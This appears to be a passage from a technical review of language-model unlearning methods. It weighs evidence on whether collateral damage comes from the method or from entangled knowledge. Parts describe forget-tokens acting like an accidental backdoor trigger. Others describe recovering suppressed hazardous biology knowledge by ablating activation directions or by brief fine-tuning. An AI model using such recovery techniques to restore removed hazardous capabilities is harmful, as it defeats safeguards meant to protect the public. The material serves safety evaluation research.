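An evaluator can get around some of these failures by using a multiple-choice test and taking whichever of the options A to D the model gives the highest probability, rather than reading what it writes. A model that would have written gibberish or refused can still get the question right. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked at these scores after using NPO and RMU to remove hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On one WMDP question about viruses, both models chose the same wrong option. When asked for a free answer,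 the NPO model repeated a meaningless string and the RMU model wrote an irrelevant sentence.

NPO had pushed the logits of all four options down to similarly low values, far below those of the tokens in its gibberish output. RMU had left the overall pattern of logits closer to the original but changed how the options ranked. The NPO model's wrong choice therefore reflected a general suppression of all the options, so it is weak evidence of whether the model still knew the answer.

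Evaluators can check for format problems by putting a few worked examples before the question. Fan and colleagues used two examples whenever they scored free answers on WMDP. The original model's answers matched the correct one 70% of the time, compared with 16% for RMU and 2% for NPO. An unfamiliar answer format is therefore unlikely to explain NPO's failure, but we can't tell from this check whether the model lost knowledge or had a deeper breakdown in writing.

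Fan and colleagues also compared test formats for abilities that unlearning did not target. They used three multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, and two that require written answers: GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. NPO and similar methods did much more damage on the written tests than on the multiple-choice ones, while RMU preserved written answers better.

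The two methods differed more than this summary suggests, even on multiple choice. NPO scored 46% on MMLU and RMU 60%, although both had cut WMDP accuracy to near the 25% expected from guessing (28% for NPO and 27% for RMU). NPO therefore reduced general knowledge by 14 points more than RMU did for a similar amount of forgetting, at least as measured by multiple choice.

The written and multiple-choice tests covered different subjects, so the gap between them mixes the effect of format with the effect of subject. Asking the same untargeted questions in both formats would avoid this problem. *RA²* (2026) comes close, with 500 questions from each of two variants of MMLU, one of which puts hazardous WMDP material before the question. It measured the probability of the complete correct answer and also had the models write their own answers. GA and GradDiff produced broken output throughout, so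 a written test would show almost total collateral damage from these methods, however much knowledge the models still had.

RMU's results depended on what came before the question. *RA²* scored how closely the wording of each unlearned model's answers matched the original model's, on a scale from 0 to 100. RMU scored 49 on the ordinary variant but 28 on the variant that put WMDP material before the question. The gap is only suggestive because the two variants may differ in difficulty, but it is consistent with a model that still knows the general material and fails when hazardous text is nearby.

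*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) similarly found that, on its own retained questions, models kept more of their ability to recognise answers than to produce them. Models also did poorly on questions that gave a claim and a reason and asked whether the reason explained the claim. They often judged each statement correctly but got the connection wrong. Probabilities of single answers would miss this kind of damage, so a good multiple-choice score doesn't prove that an ability is intact.

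### Suppressed or destroyed?

If an ability has only been suppressed, a little further training should bring it back. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six methods on two language models, Yi-6B and Qwen-2.5-7B. GA and NPO were each tested with and without a penalty for departing from the original model's outputs on the retain set. The other two methods were GradDiff and random labels. The material to be forgotten was scientific abstracts and computer code for Yi-6B, and mathematical reasoning for Qwen. Some runs used a single request to forget, and others used a series of up to 100.

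After unlearning, they briefly fine-tuned each model again, usually on the forgotten texts, and checked what it recovered. They also recorded the model's internal activations before and after. One of their measures, which they call mean PCA distance, is how far the average activation at each layer has moved along the two directions in which the original model's activations vary most.

The table shows GA on Yi-6B after 100 requests at three learning rates, where a higher rate means larger steps. Accuracy is in per cent. CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test with five options, so guessing would score about 20%.

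| Model | Retained texts | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | PCA distance, retained texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.5 | 73.1 | 39.6 | 0 |
| Low rate, unlearned | 14.4 | 69.5 | 12.3 | 6.9 |
| Low rate, retrained | 65.2 | 73.4 | 39.9 | 1.6 |
| Middle rate, unlearned | 6.2 | 19.6 | 0.0 | 8.8 |
| Middle rate, retrained | 65.0 | 70.2 | 39.9 | 1.1 |
| High rate, unlearned | 0.0 | 19.3 | 0.0 | 121.5 |
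| High rate, retrained | 1.8 | 19.7 | 0.0 | 95.3 |

The models unlearned at the middle and high rates did equally badly on all three tests. At the middle rate, the activations had moved only slightly, and brief fine-tuning restored almost everything. At the high rate, they had moved about 14 times as far, and fine-tuning restored almost nothing. The test scores alone couldn't distinguish a model with blocked output from one with deep internal damage.

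Xu and colleagues explain the difference by the size and spread of the weight changes. A small change near the output can greatly alter a model's probabilities while leaving its earlier layers almost untouched. Larger changes in many layers compound and distort the features themselves. This explanation is more an intuition than a theory, because it doesn't predict where the boundary lies. GA was the most prone to lasting damage, while NPO generally moved the activations less. The same broad patterns appeared when Xu and colleagues added four more methods, including RMU, and several newer models.

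Xu and colleagues report that putting five worked examples from the forget set in the prompt did not restore a model whose general performance had collapsed, even where fine-tuning did. This weakens the format check described above, which can show that a model kept its knowledge but not that it lost it.

### What quick recovery shows

Recovery is most informative when the new training data couldn't have taught the ability. After brief training on scientific abstracts and code, the middle-rate model in the table went from 0% to 39.9% on school mathematics and from 19.6% to 70.2% on common-sense questions. It can hardly have learned these subjects from those texts, so most of the damage must have been suppression, which a better method could presumably have avoided.

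Recovered accuracy on similar texts is harder to interpret. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns that fine-tuning may add new information to a model as well as reveal what was already there. Suppose a model loses some immunology after a developer removes virology, and an evaluator then trains it on immunology. A better score could mean that the knowledge had survived or that the model has just learned it from the new training. To tell which, the evaluator could give the same training to a model that never learned immunology and see whether it improves as quickly.

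Another problem with training on the forget set is that it also restores the target knowledge. If the immunology functionally depended on the virology, both would return together, so fast recovery is compatible with either functional dependence or suppression. Training on unrelated data avoids this problem, although Xu and colleagues found that models recovered more slowly with it.

A failure to recover isn't conclusive either, because the fine-tuning can itself do damage. After six unlearning requests at the high learning rate, GradDiff left Yi-6B with 64.0% accuracy on the retained texts and 37.8% on GSM8K. After the fine-tuning meant to repair the model, the scores were 54.4% and 7.3%. Someone who saw only the final scores would blame the unlearning for losses that mostly occurred during the fine-tuning.

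Some collateral damage seems to last. Xu and colleagues tried a version of GradDiff that updates only the weights with the most influence on the forget set. Accuracy on the retained texts fell from 65.5% to 55.9% and rose only to 58.3% after training on half of the retain set. The lasting loss may come from weights that the forgotten and retained texts share, or the training may have been too short. The researchers didn't compare the result with a model never trained on the forgotten texts.

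Entanglement may have contributed to the loss of an ability even if the ability comes back quickly. If virology and immunology use the same pathway and gradient ascent blocks it, a little training may reopen it for both. Quick recovery shows that the knowledge survived, but not that the two subjects were separate.

### The order in which abilities fail

Even if gradient ascent does far more damage than necessary, entanglement could still explain why it harms some abilities before others. Its loss has no lower bound, which explains why the damage keeps growing but not why one subject fails after ten steps and another after a hundred. In linear models, overlap with the unlearned material determines each neighbouring subject's share of the damage. If the same is true of language models, a diverging method magnifies a pattern that was already in the network.

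In the low-rate run in the table, abilities did fail at different speeds. Accuracy fell by 78% of its original value on the retained texts and by 69% on GSM8K, but by only 5% on CommonsenseQA. These differences could come from the test format rather than from how close each ability lies to scientific abstracts and code. CommonsenseQA was the only multiple-choice test of the three, and written answers are more fragile whatever the subject. A model that gets each token right 99.9% of the time has about a 90% chance of writing a 100-token solution without a mistake, but at 99% per token the chance is only about 37%. A small, uniform loss of reliability would therefore ruin long mathematical solutions while hardly affecting a choice among five options.

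An experimenter could separate these possibilities by keeping the question format fixed and changing the forget set. If removing virology hurts immunology before contract law, and removing property law does the reverse, general fragility can't explain the order. The order would have to come from some relation between the forgotten and damaged material, though that relation could be shared vocabulary rather than shared knowledge. If the same abilities fail first whatever the experimenter removes, the order is evidence of which abilities are fragile, not of entanglement. The experimenter would also have to measure early in the run, because any order disappears once GA has reduced every score to chance, as it had at the middle rate.

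## Mechanism studies: noise injected into a model's activations

RMU's loss has a lower limit, unlike that of gradient ascent, which does much of its damage because it lacks one. RMU usually lowers a model's MMLU score only slightly, but one word from the forget set can make an RMU model fail an unrelated question that it would otherwise get right.

### How RMU works

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, the token's activation, and passes it on to the next layer. Li and colleagues introduced RMU in 2024 together with the WMDP test. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, analyse why it works. In their experiments on the language model Zephyr-7B, a standard run has five steps:

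1. Choose a layer, here the seventh, and keep a frozen copy of the original model.
2. Draw a random vector u of length 1 and multiply it by a scale c, here 6.5. The result, cu, stays fixed for the whole run.
3. Give the model a forget text and measure the squared distance between its activations at that layer and cu. This is the forget term.
4. Give both models a retain text, here from Wikipedia, and measure the squared distance between their activations. This is the retain term.
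5. Adjust the weights of the chosen layer and the two before it to reduce both terms, then repeat with new texts, 500 times in all.

Write h_θ(x) for the activations of the model in training and h_0(x) for those of the frozen copy. The loss is

L_RMU = E_F‖h_θ(x) − cu‖² + α · E_R‖h_θ(x) − h_0(x)‖²,

where α, here 1,200, sets the weight of the retain term. Neither term can fall below zero, so RMU has no reason to keep pushing once the activations on forget texts reach cu.

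The layers after the seventh keep their old weights, but they fail on hazardous text because they now receive nearly the same activations regardless of the text's content. RMU cut Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP biology questions from 63.7% to 28.8%, close to chance, while its accuracy on MMLU fell only from 58.1% to 56.8%.

The scale c has to suit the layer. A larger c makes the model forget more but also lowers its MMLU score. From about the eleventh layer on, a scale of 6.5 hardly works, because the activations there are already longer than that and training fails to move them to the target. To fix this, Dang and colleagues propose Adaptive RMU, which replaces c with β times the length of the original model's activation on the same text. The target becomes β‖h_0(x)‖u, so with β set to 5 it is always five times as long as the activation it replaces. This made unlearning effective at most layers.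 At the seventh layer, it cut biology accuracy further than RMU did, to 23.7%, but MMLU also fell further, to 55.0%.

### One wrong option

MMLU questions rarely contain the vocabulary of a hazardous forget set, so a good MMLU score doesn't show how an unlearned model performs when that vocabulary appears. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, tested this by replacing one wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the WMDP forget set. They call such a term a forget-token. One anatomy question is about the effect of pressure on the facial nerve where it leaves the skull, and the correct answer, paralysis of the facial muscles, is still among the options.

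An absurd option should, if anything, make a question easier, and the original Zephyr-7B did score slightly higher on the altered questions (59.8%) than on the ordinary ones (58.4%).

Nine unlearned versions of the model did worse. Three came from representation-misdirection methods: RMU, adaptive RMU and a variant that adds a random vector to the existing activation. The other six came from three preference-optimisation methods, each run with two different retain losses. These methods, which train on the probabilities of whole answers, were NPO, a simplified NPO, and DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which teaches the model to prefer "I don't know" to the forgotten answer.

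On the altered questions, the representation-misdirection models' accuracy was on average 23.3% lower than the original model's, and the preference-optimisation models' was 43.3% lower. These are relative drops. The original model scored 59.8%, so they amount to about 14 and 26 percentage points. Ordinary collateral damage explains little of these drops. The RMU model scored 56.8% on the ordinary questions and 47.3% on the altered ones, while one DPO model fell from 53.5% to 24.9%, which is no better than guessing.

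Dang and colleagues took this test from Thaker and colleagues, who had shown in a 2025 position paper that forget-tokens in harmless questions disrupt RMU models.

### An accidental trigger

Dang and colleagues compare the effect to a backdoor attack, in which an attacker tampers with training data so that a particular word makes the model misbehave. An unlearning developer does something similar by accident, because RMU trains the model to produce noise for every token of the forget texts. "SARS-CoV-2" is common in those texts but presumably rare in the Wikipedia articles of the retain set, so the model can reduce its loss by learning to produce noise whenever that word appears. In the anatomy question, the noise spreads from the odd option to later tokens, including the point where the model chooses its answer.

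They also work out how the size of the noise affects the output. Suppose a forget-token adds random noise with variance η to the activations of a harmless question. If the noise is small, the change in the model's output approximately follows a normal distribution,

Δ ~ N(0, η JᵀJ),

where J measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the activations. The typical change grows with the square root of η, so noise with four times the variance shifts the output twice as far.

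A larger c gives the activations of forget texts a more distant target, so more noise should leak into harmless questions that share a word with them. In experiments at the seventh layer, accuracy on the altered questions did tend to fall as c or β increased. But a larger c also makes the model forget more, and deeper layers need a larger c for unlearning to work at all, so Dang and colleagues recommend unlearning at an early layer. The experiments didn't hold forgetting constant, so some of the decline in accuracy may come from more thorough forgetting rather than from noisier activations.

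The account fits preference optimisation less well, because those methods don't aim at a noise vector. To connect the two families, Dang and colleagues show that adding noise v of variance μ to an activation z raises the expected loss on a forget text:

E[ℓ(z + v)] ≈ ℓ(z) + (μ/2) · Tr(H),

where H is the curvature of the loss, which they assume is positive. They conclude that methods which raise the loss directly have much the same effect as noise. But the formula only shows that noise raises the loss. A method can also raise the loss in other ways, for instance by making one particular wrong answer very likely. They do report that, on forget texts, the layer after the seventh was less sensitive to added noise in both families than in the original model, which is some evidence of a common mechanism.

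If forget-tokens work as triggers, the hazardous knowledge should still be in the model. To test this, Dang and colleagues calculated the average difference between the unlearned and original models' activations on hazardous questions, then removed that direction at each layer. The RMU model's accuracy on WMDP biology rose from 28.0% to 64.0%, close to the original model's 64.5%. One direction per layer can hardly hold the answers to more than a thousand questions, so RMU had left nearly all of this knowledge in place.

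When the researchers calculated the direction from cybersecurity material instead, biology accuracy still rose to 61.2%. Retraining unlearned models only on cybersecurity texts also restored some of their biology knowledge, which those texts can't have taught. The two subjects have little content in common, but the developers had suppressed both in the same way, so unlearning most likely created the link between them. Someone who saw only the test scores might think the subjects were already entangled in the original model.

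### A repair that adds more noise

Dang and colleagues propose a repair called Random Noise Augmentation (RNA). It leaves the forget term alone and adds a little random noise δ to the original model's activations on retain texts. For RMU, the retain term becomes

α · E_R‖h_θ(x) − (h_0(x) + δ)‖².

The repair is meant to make the model less sensitive to the noise that a forget-token causes. The theory gives this only modest support, because the probability that the repair cancels a forget-token's effect is less than one half, however large the added noise. The case for the repair therefore depends on the experiments.

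The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of four of the nine methods before and after the repair. The DPO row shows results for the version whose accuracy fell to the level of random guessing.

| Model | WMDP | MMLU | MMLU with forget-token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.4 | 58.4 | 59.8 |
| RMU | 28.2 → 29.8 | 56.8 → 56.9 | 47.3 → 52.3 |
| Adaptive RMU | 28.6 → 30.0 | 56.7 → 56.4 | 43.3 → 56.6 |
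| NPO | 27.2 → 27.7 | 55.8 → 55.5 | 29.4 → 48.0 |
| DPO | 25.9 → 29.2 | 53.5 → 53.0 | 24.9 → 56.0 |

On average, the repair recovered 66.3% of the lost accuracy for representation misdirection and 51.7% for preference optimisation. Individual results ranged widely, from 18.5% for one version of NPO to 91.4% for the DPO model in the table. For plain RMU, the repair recovered only about a third. Dang and colleagues tried at least ten noise levels for each representation-misdirection method and reported the best, so the figures are probably somewhat too high.

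Damage that a developer can repair without giving up any forgetting was not forced by shared knowledge. As in the comparison of GA with NPO, the starting network and the forget set were the same with and without the repair. For RMU, even the objective was the same on average. Since δ is random, averages zero and doesn't depend on the weights,

E‖h_θ(x) − (h_0(x) + δ)‖² = ‖h_θ(x) − h_0(x)‖² + E‖δ‖²,

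and the last term is a constant. The repair only made the individual training steps noisier, which was enough to change how the model reacted to a word.

Forgetting weakened slightly, with WMDP accuracy rising by 0.5 to 3.3 points across the nine methods, but that seems too little to explain the improvement. Adaptive RMU's forgetting, for example, fell by about 5%, while the method recovered about four fifths of its loss on the altered questions. Dang and colleagues also tried dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. One version of NPO became almost immune to the forget-token, but its WMDP accuracy was 51.9%, so it had barely forgotten anything.

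More seriously, repaired models generally relearned the hazardous material faster than unrepaired ones. Models with equal WMDP scores may therefore differ in how firmly they suppress the knowledge. A developer worried about someone retraining a published model might reasonably reject the repair.

### Shared words and shared knowledge

A defender of the entanglement explanation could reply that a shared word is itself a shared representation. The model processes "SARS-CoV-2" with the same weights in a virology paper and an anatomy question, so a change made for one also affects the other. This reply is correct under the definition of entanglement as shared structure.

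But the shared structure here represents a word, not the knowledge that the question tests. Two texts overlap lexically if they use the same words, and conceptually if knowledge from one helps in understanding the other. A question about how flu vaccines work overlaps conceptually with virology even if it avoids every technical term. The facial nerve question overlaps only lexically, and only because an experimenter added the word. Conceptual overlap may force a developer to give up something useful, but a model can in principle avoid that loss when the overlap is only lexical, by learning to react to the subject of a passage and ignore a stray word. Several of the repaired models came close to doing so.

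The paper's main text gives the inserted option as "SARS-CoV-2", but its sample question has "SARS-CoV-19", which is not the name of any virus. If the experiments used "SARS-CoV-19", familiar fragments of a name were enough to disrupt the models.

Other results are harder to assign to one kind of overlap. Dang and colleagues inserted various two-word phrases from the forget set and found that phrases closer in meaning to their source documents did more harm. Meaning may therefore matter as well as wording, but the phrases closest in meaning to a virology paper are also likely to be rare in Wikipedia articles, so the retain term protects them least. Testing phrases that are equally rare in the retain set but differ in how close they are in meaning to their source documents would help separate the two explanations.

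Longer phrases did more damage to plain RMU. The RMU model's accuracy was 52.7% with inserted phrases of 2 words or word fragments, 48.3% with 4, 44.6% with 8 and 41.8% with 16, and the repair lowered each score slightly further. Some of this drop may not be a fault, because a developer who uses RMU wants the model to fail when it reads hazardous text, and the longest phrases may be enough to count as such. But the question around the phrase is still harmless, so the user loses a correct answer.

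The study provides less evidence about knowledge that is actually close to the target. Dang and colleagues also tested the models on MMLU's college biology and computer security questions without inserting anything, and report that the repair improved accuracy there too. This suggests that some of the damage to neighbouring subjects was also avoidable, but these questions share both words and concepts with the forget set, so the improvement could have come from either.

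### Choosing the side effect

If the noise target causes side effects, changing the target should change them, even if the forget set stays the same. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the random vector with one that represents a concept.

One of their concepts was truthfulness. They took half of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, with true and false answers to each. They trained a simple classifier on the original model's activations to distinguish the true answers from the false ones, and used its weights as a direction in activation space. During unlearning, they trained the model to shift its activations on WMDP forget texts along this direction, and repeated the procedure with a random direction for comparison. The table gives accuracy in per cent, using the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA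 with one correct answer per question.

| Model | Target | TruthfulQA | MMLU | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original model | 39.0 | 58.4 | 54.4 |
| | Random vector | 38.4 | 55.9 | 25.6 |
| | Truth vector | 44.9 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Mistral-7B | Original model | 28.2 | 59.6 | 55.7 |
| | Random vector | 28.6 | 53.6 | 25.5 |
| | Truth vector | 34.1 | 53.0 | 25.0 |

Only the truth vector clearly raised the multiple-choice scores, by 5.9 points on both models. Written answers to the half of the questions that the classifier hadn't seen also improved more with the truth vector than with the random one. On Mistral-7B, the truth-vector run forgot slightly more than the random-vector run, so weaker forgetting can't explain its better TruthfulQA score.

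Other vectors had different side effects. With a vector for refusal, Llama-3-8B refused every harmless instruction in the test, compared with about 5% after unlearning with a random vector. The two runs had almost identical MMLU scores (62.5% and 62.7%), so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the refusals. With a vector for the task of naming a country's capital, Zephyr-7B's accuracy on bare prompts that didn't state the task rose from 24.6% to 69.0%.

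The forget set can't explain these differences, because it was the same hazardous biology and cybersecurity each time. Truthfulness also changed without unlearning. When Dang and colleagues added the truth vector to the original model's activations as it ran, its TruthfulQA scores rose as well, but it didn't selectively lose the hazardous knowledge. The most likely explanation is that training the model to shift its activations on forget texts also shifts them on other texts, despite the retain term. This makes answers more truthful if the vector represents truthfulness, but may only cause errors if the vector is random.

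This experiment doesn't test RMU itself, because RMU replaces an activation with a fixed vector, while the method in *Beyond forgetting* adds a vector to the existing activation. With either the random or the truth vector, MMLU fell by about 3 points on Zephyr-7B and 6 on Mistral-7B compared with the original models. That loss could come from disturbing the activations in any direction, or from structure that MMLU subjects share with the forget set. Changing the vector can't show which explanation is right, because the amount of leakage may depend on the network even if its content depends on the vector.

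## Experiments that change the method and keep the forget set

Swapping a random vector for a truth vector changed one part of a method and did not explain the MMLU loss. Researchers can also run entirely different methods on the same model with the same forget set. Neither the model nor the forget set can then explain on its own why one method does more damage than another.

### An upper bound on forced damage

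If one method forgets as much as another and does less damage, the other method's extra damage was avoidable. The better method's result shows that a model can lose the target knowledge and keep more of the rest.

The inference doesn't work in reverse, because a more precise method may still be possible even if every known one does damage. Comparing methods therefore gives an upper bound on the damage that shared knowledge makes unavoidable. Take all the methods m that have removed the same amount of the target, and let D_m(c) be the damage each does to topic c. Then

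forced damage to c ≤ the smallest D_m(c) among known methods.

A new method can lower this bound but never raise it.

Suppose three methods each cut a model's virology score by 40 points. The table gives the points lost on four other topics. All the numbers are invented.

| Method (invented) | Immunology | Cell biology | Chemistry | Contract law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 12 | 9 | 8 |
| B | 9 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
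| C | 14 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Smallest loss | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Removing this much virology requires losing at most 9 points in immunology and none in contract law. Method A lost 20 points in immunology and 8 in contract law, so the method itself caused at least 11 points of the immunology loss and all of the contract law loss. The other 9 immunology points may be an unavoidable result of removing the virology, or they may come from a flaw that all three methods share.

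These bounds apply to each topic separately, and no method in the table reaches all four at once. B spares immunology but damages cell biology, while C does the reverse. The bottom row adds up to 13 points, but the lowest total for any one method is 19. A better method might protect both topics, or protecting one in this network might always damage the other.

Only a proof can show that some damage is unavoidable for every method, including those nobody has tried. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) proves that in multimodal models, which process images as well as text, pushing the score on pretrained knowledge below a set threshold must damage some other knowledge. The proof relies on assumptions about the region around the original weights, so it doesn't cover methods that move the weights outside that region. When the knowledge to be removed was added by fine-tuning, all of this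 damage is avoidable, because the developer could go back to the model from before the fine-tuning. The condition that Chen and colleagues derive in *How Hard Can It Be?*, which a developer can check before unlearning begins, also identifies unavoidable damage, but only for a single update.

### Matching methods for forgetting

Raw comparisons between methods often have no clear winner. When Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, compared GA with NPO, GA removed more of the target and NPO preserved more of everything else. To make the two comparable, they mixed each unlearned model's weights with those of the original:

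θ_mix = (1 − α) · θ_original + α · θ_unlearned.

Lowering α undoes some of the unlearning. For each method, α was chosen so that the mixed model kept a set level of performance on untargeted data, and the methods were then compared by how much of the target remained. NPO did better overall. Comparing forgetting at equal damage answers the same question as comparing damage at equal forgetting.

They measured both by extraction strength, the share of an answer that a model can complete when given the beginning. If a model needs the first 6 tokens of a 20-token answer to reproduce the rest, its extraction strength is 0.7.

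Wang and colleagues also found that well-chosen settings greatly improved many older methods, and that variants of GA could then outperform more advanced ones. One badly tuned run is therefore weak evidence of how much damage a method must cause.

*GRU* (2025) used the same mixing procedure to test a correction for conflicts between the forget and retain gradients. At retention thresholds of 85%, 90% and 95%, the correction made both GA and NPO forget more. Without the correction, the trade-off between forgetting and retention was therefore worse than it had to be.

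Researchers can also match the amount of forgetting directly. Wybitul and colleagues compared three methods at the same rise in forget loss and found that RMU did by far the least damage. But methods that forget equally on one test may not do so on another. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* compared RMU and NPO on several tasks built from WMDP questions and found that which was more effective depended heavily on the task.

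Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, use a stricter test, which counts a fact as forgotten only if the model doesn't reveal it under any of many phrasings. In one experiment, they made Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct forget 25 facts about the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. GradDiff left one fact recoverable and lowered accuracy on the retained questions from 51.1% to 45.2%. Their own method, JensUn++, trains the model to refuse and adjusts the balance between the forget and retain losses during the run. It left no fact recoverable and lowered accuracy only to 50.5%. (RMU drops out of this comparison because it didn't forget the facts when questions approached them indirectly.)

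By this test, at most 0.6 points of the average loss were unavoidable. But the retained questions ranged from other facts about the shuttle to general knowledge, so damage to the topics closest to the forgotten facts could be heavier than the average.

### Eight methods on one model

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight methods to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The forget set was excerpts from biology papers, and the retain set was text from Wikipedia. They saved eight checkpoints (copies of the model) at regular intervals during each run.

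Four of the methods need introducing:

- ELM trains the model to imitate one that knows nothing about the subject.
- Representation Rerouting (RR) makes the activations on forget texts unrelated to what they were before.
- Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) trains the model against simulated attempts to restore the knowledge.
- PullBack & proJect (PB&J) removes directions associated with the target from the activations.

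The table shows the best checkpoint for six of the eight methods. AGIEval, like MMLU, is a multiple-choice test scored by accuracy in per cent. MT-Bench requires long written answers and is scored out of 10.

| Model | WMDP biology | MMLU | AGIEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 64 | 41 | 7.8 |
| ELM | 24 | 59 | 37 | 7.6 |
| GradDiff | 25 | 52 | 32 | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26 | 59 | 42 | 6.8 |
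| RR | 26 | 61 | 44 | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28 | 54 | 31 | 1.2 |
| PB&J | 31 | 63 | 40 | 7.8 |

ELM, GradDiff, RMU and RR all cut WMDP accuracy to between 24% and 26%. GradDiff also lowered MMLU by 12 points and left the model barely able to write fluently, while RR lowered MMLU by only 3 points and MT-Bench by 0.2. So at most about 3 points of MMLU loss were unavoidable at this measured level of forgetting.

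One weakness of this comparison is that WMDP scores can't fall much below about 25%, the score from guessing, however much knowledge a model loses. GradDiff may therefore have removed more biology than RR without scoring lower. Comparing checkpoints that both score, say, 40% would avoid this problem.

Che and colleagues rank the methods by an unlearning score, which subtracts lost utility from the drop in WMDP accuracy and divides the result by the largest possible drop. A score of 1 means perfect unlearning. This score can't replace comparing methods at the same level of forgetting. PB&J and RMU scored almost the same (0.85 and 0.84), but PB&J cut WMDP accuracy by 39 points and lost about half a point of utility, while RMU cut it by 44 points and lost about 6. RMU might have done as little damage as PB&J if Che and colleagues had stopped it when WMDP accuracy had fallen by 39 points.

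### RippleBench

None of these tests focuses on the subjects closest to hazardous biology. Rinberg and colleagues built RippleBench to cover them and tested the models that Che and colleagues had released. They made the questions in four steps:

1. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, named the main topic of each WMDP biology question, for example *Bacillus anthracis*. This gave 584 seed topics.
2. A search tool found the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest in meaning to each seed topic.
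3. Claude extracted the main facts from each article and wrote five multiple-choice questions about them.
4. After removing faulty output, they had 352,961 different questions.

The original and unlearned models then answered the questions, and the average loss at each distance from the seed topics gave each method's ripple curve. Rinberg and colleagues measured distance by either an article's rank in the search results or the similarity of the two articles' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning).

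For "Influenza B virus", the ten closest articles include other influenza viruses. Rhinovirus ranks between 50 and 100, and herd immunity between 250 and 500. Beyond 500, the results include lists of films. When one article was among the ten closest and the other was far away, human raters picked the closer one 85% to 97% of the time. When both were far away, they did no better than chance, so small differences between large distances mean little.

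All eight methods did the most damage near the target, but their curves differed:

- ELM's accuracy recovered smoothly with distance.
- RMU's also recovered with distance, at a rate of its own.
- GradDiff and TAR caused steep losses that persisted at every distance.
- RR and PB&J stayed close to the original model on distant topics.

Since RR forgot about as much as GradDiff on WMDP, most of GradDiff's damage to distant topics was avoidable. The results give a looser bound on unavoidable damage near the target, where every method did substantial damage. Some of that damage was intended. For example, the closest neighbour of "2001 anthrax attacks" is "Anthrax weaponization", which a developer would certainly want the model to forget.

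The curves also depend on when the run stops. ELM's accuracy on topics near the target dropped sharply at early checkpoints and then partly recovered, while RMU's fell steadily. If ELM's WMDP score stayed low while those topics recovered, the early damage to them was avoidable. If the WMDP score recovered too, the model may have forgotten less by the end. Plotting damage against the WMDP score at each checkpoint would show which happened.

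RippleBench may distort the curves because it measures distance from one seed topic at a time, while the methods were meant to remove all of the hazardous biology at once. An article 600 places away from anthrax may be a close neighbour of influenza, and RippleBench counts it at both distances. The average question is counted nearly eight times. Some of the apparent damage to distant topics may therefore be damage to close neighbours of another target.

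The correct answers are also unevenly spread, with C correct for 44% of the questions and D for only 8%. A broken model that always chose C would therefore score 36 points higher than one that always chose D, without knowing any more. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect the comparison because every model sees the same questions. That is true only if unlearning doesn't change which letters a model tends to choose, which seems least likely for the barely fluent models that GradDiff and TAR produced.

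### The gap next door

Unlearned models did far worse on WMDP questions than on RippleBench questions about the closest neighbouring topics. Rinberg and colleagues call this the "bomb-next-door" gap. They suggest that current methods suppress the exact items used in training and leave the surrounding concepts mostly intact.

However, Che and colleagues trained on biology papers, not on the WMDP questions. Their retain set came from Wikipedia, which is also the source of every RippleBench question, so the methods trained the models to preserve the kind of text that RippleBench tests. WMDP questions probably also require more specialised knowledge than encyclopedia facts, and models can score higher on RippleBench by guessing because its answers are unevenly distributed. Any of these differences could explain the gap, even if the methods affected the underlying concepts broadly.

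### Do the curves belong to the methods?

Rinberg and colleagues conclude that a ripple curve is a property of the method, because ELM's curve looked nearly the same on different models, and so did RMU's. They describe this as agreement across four model families, but they ran only ELM on all four and ran RMU on two, Llama-3 and Zephyr-7B. Zephyr-7B is a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, another of the four, so even ELM's result covers only three separately pretrained networks.

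Comparing methods on a single model gives better evidence, but the released models may differ in how much they forgot. Even across the best checkpoints Che and colleagues chose for each of the eight methods, WMDP accuracy ranged from 24% to 32%. Rinberg and colleagues also found that methods that caused more forgetting near the target tended to do more damage far from it. Some of the difference between two methods' curves may therefore come from how much each model forgot. Each method has eight checkpoints, so researchers could compare the curves again using pairs with equal WMDP scores.

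Damage declines with distance from the target under all eight methods, and this shared decline needs another explanation. It could come from the network, if nearby topics share more structure with the target. It could also come from the forget set, the retain set or the benchmark, since these too were the same for every method. For example, nearby articles share more words with biology papers, and the retain set may protect distant subjects better. The decline is therefore compatible with the view that the network and the method jointly cause the damage, but doesn't confirm it.

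### The suppression reply

A defender of the entanglement explanation can reply that a method that does little damage may only have suppressed the target knowledge. If the virology is still in the model, any immunology that relies on it will survive, even if the two are inseparable. The result then shows only that virology can be hidden with little damage. Removing it could require much more damage, and can't require less than hiding it does, because a model that has lost the knowledge can't produce it either.

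The evidence partly supports this reply. Che and colleagues found that brief further training restored much of the hazardous knowledge for every unlearning method except TAR, and TAR had left its model barely fluent.

But the reply doesn't explain GradDiff's damage. Like RR, GradDiff suppressed much of the target rather than removing it, yet it damaged the rest of the model far more. The extra damage therefore didn't come from more thorough removal.

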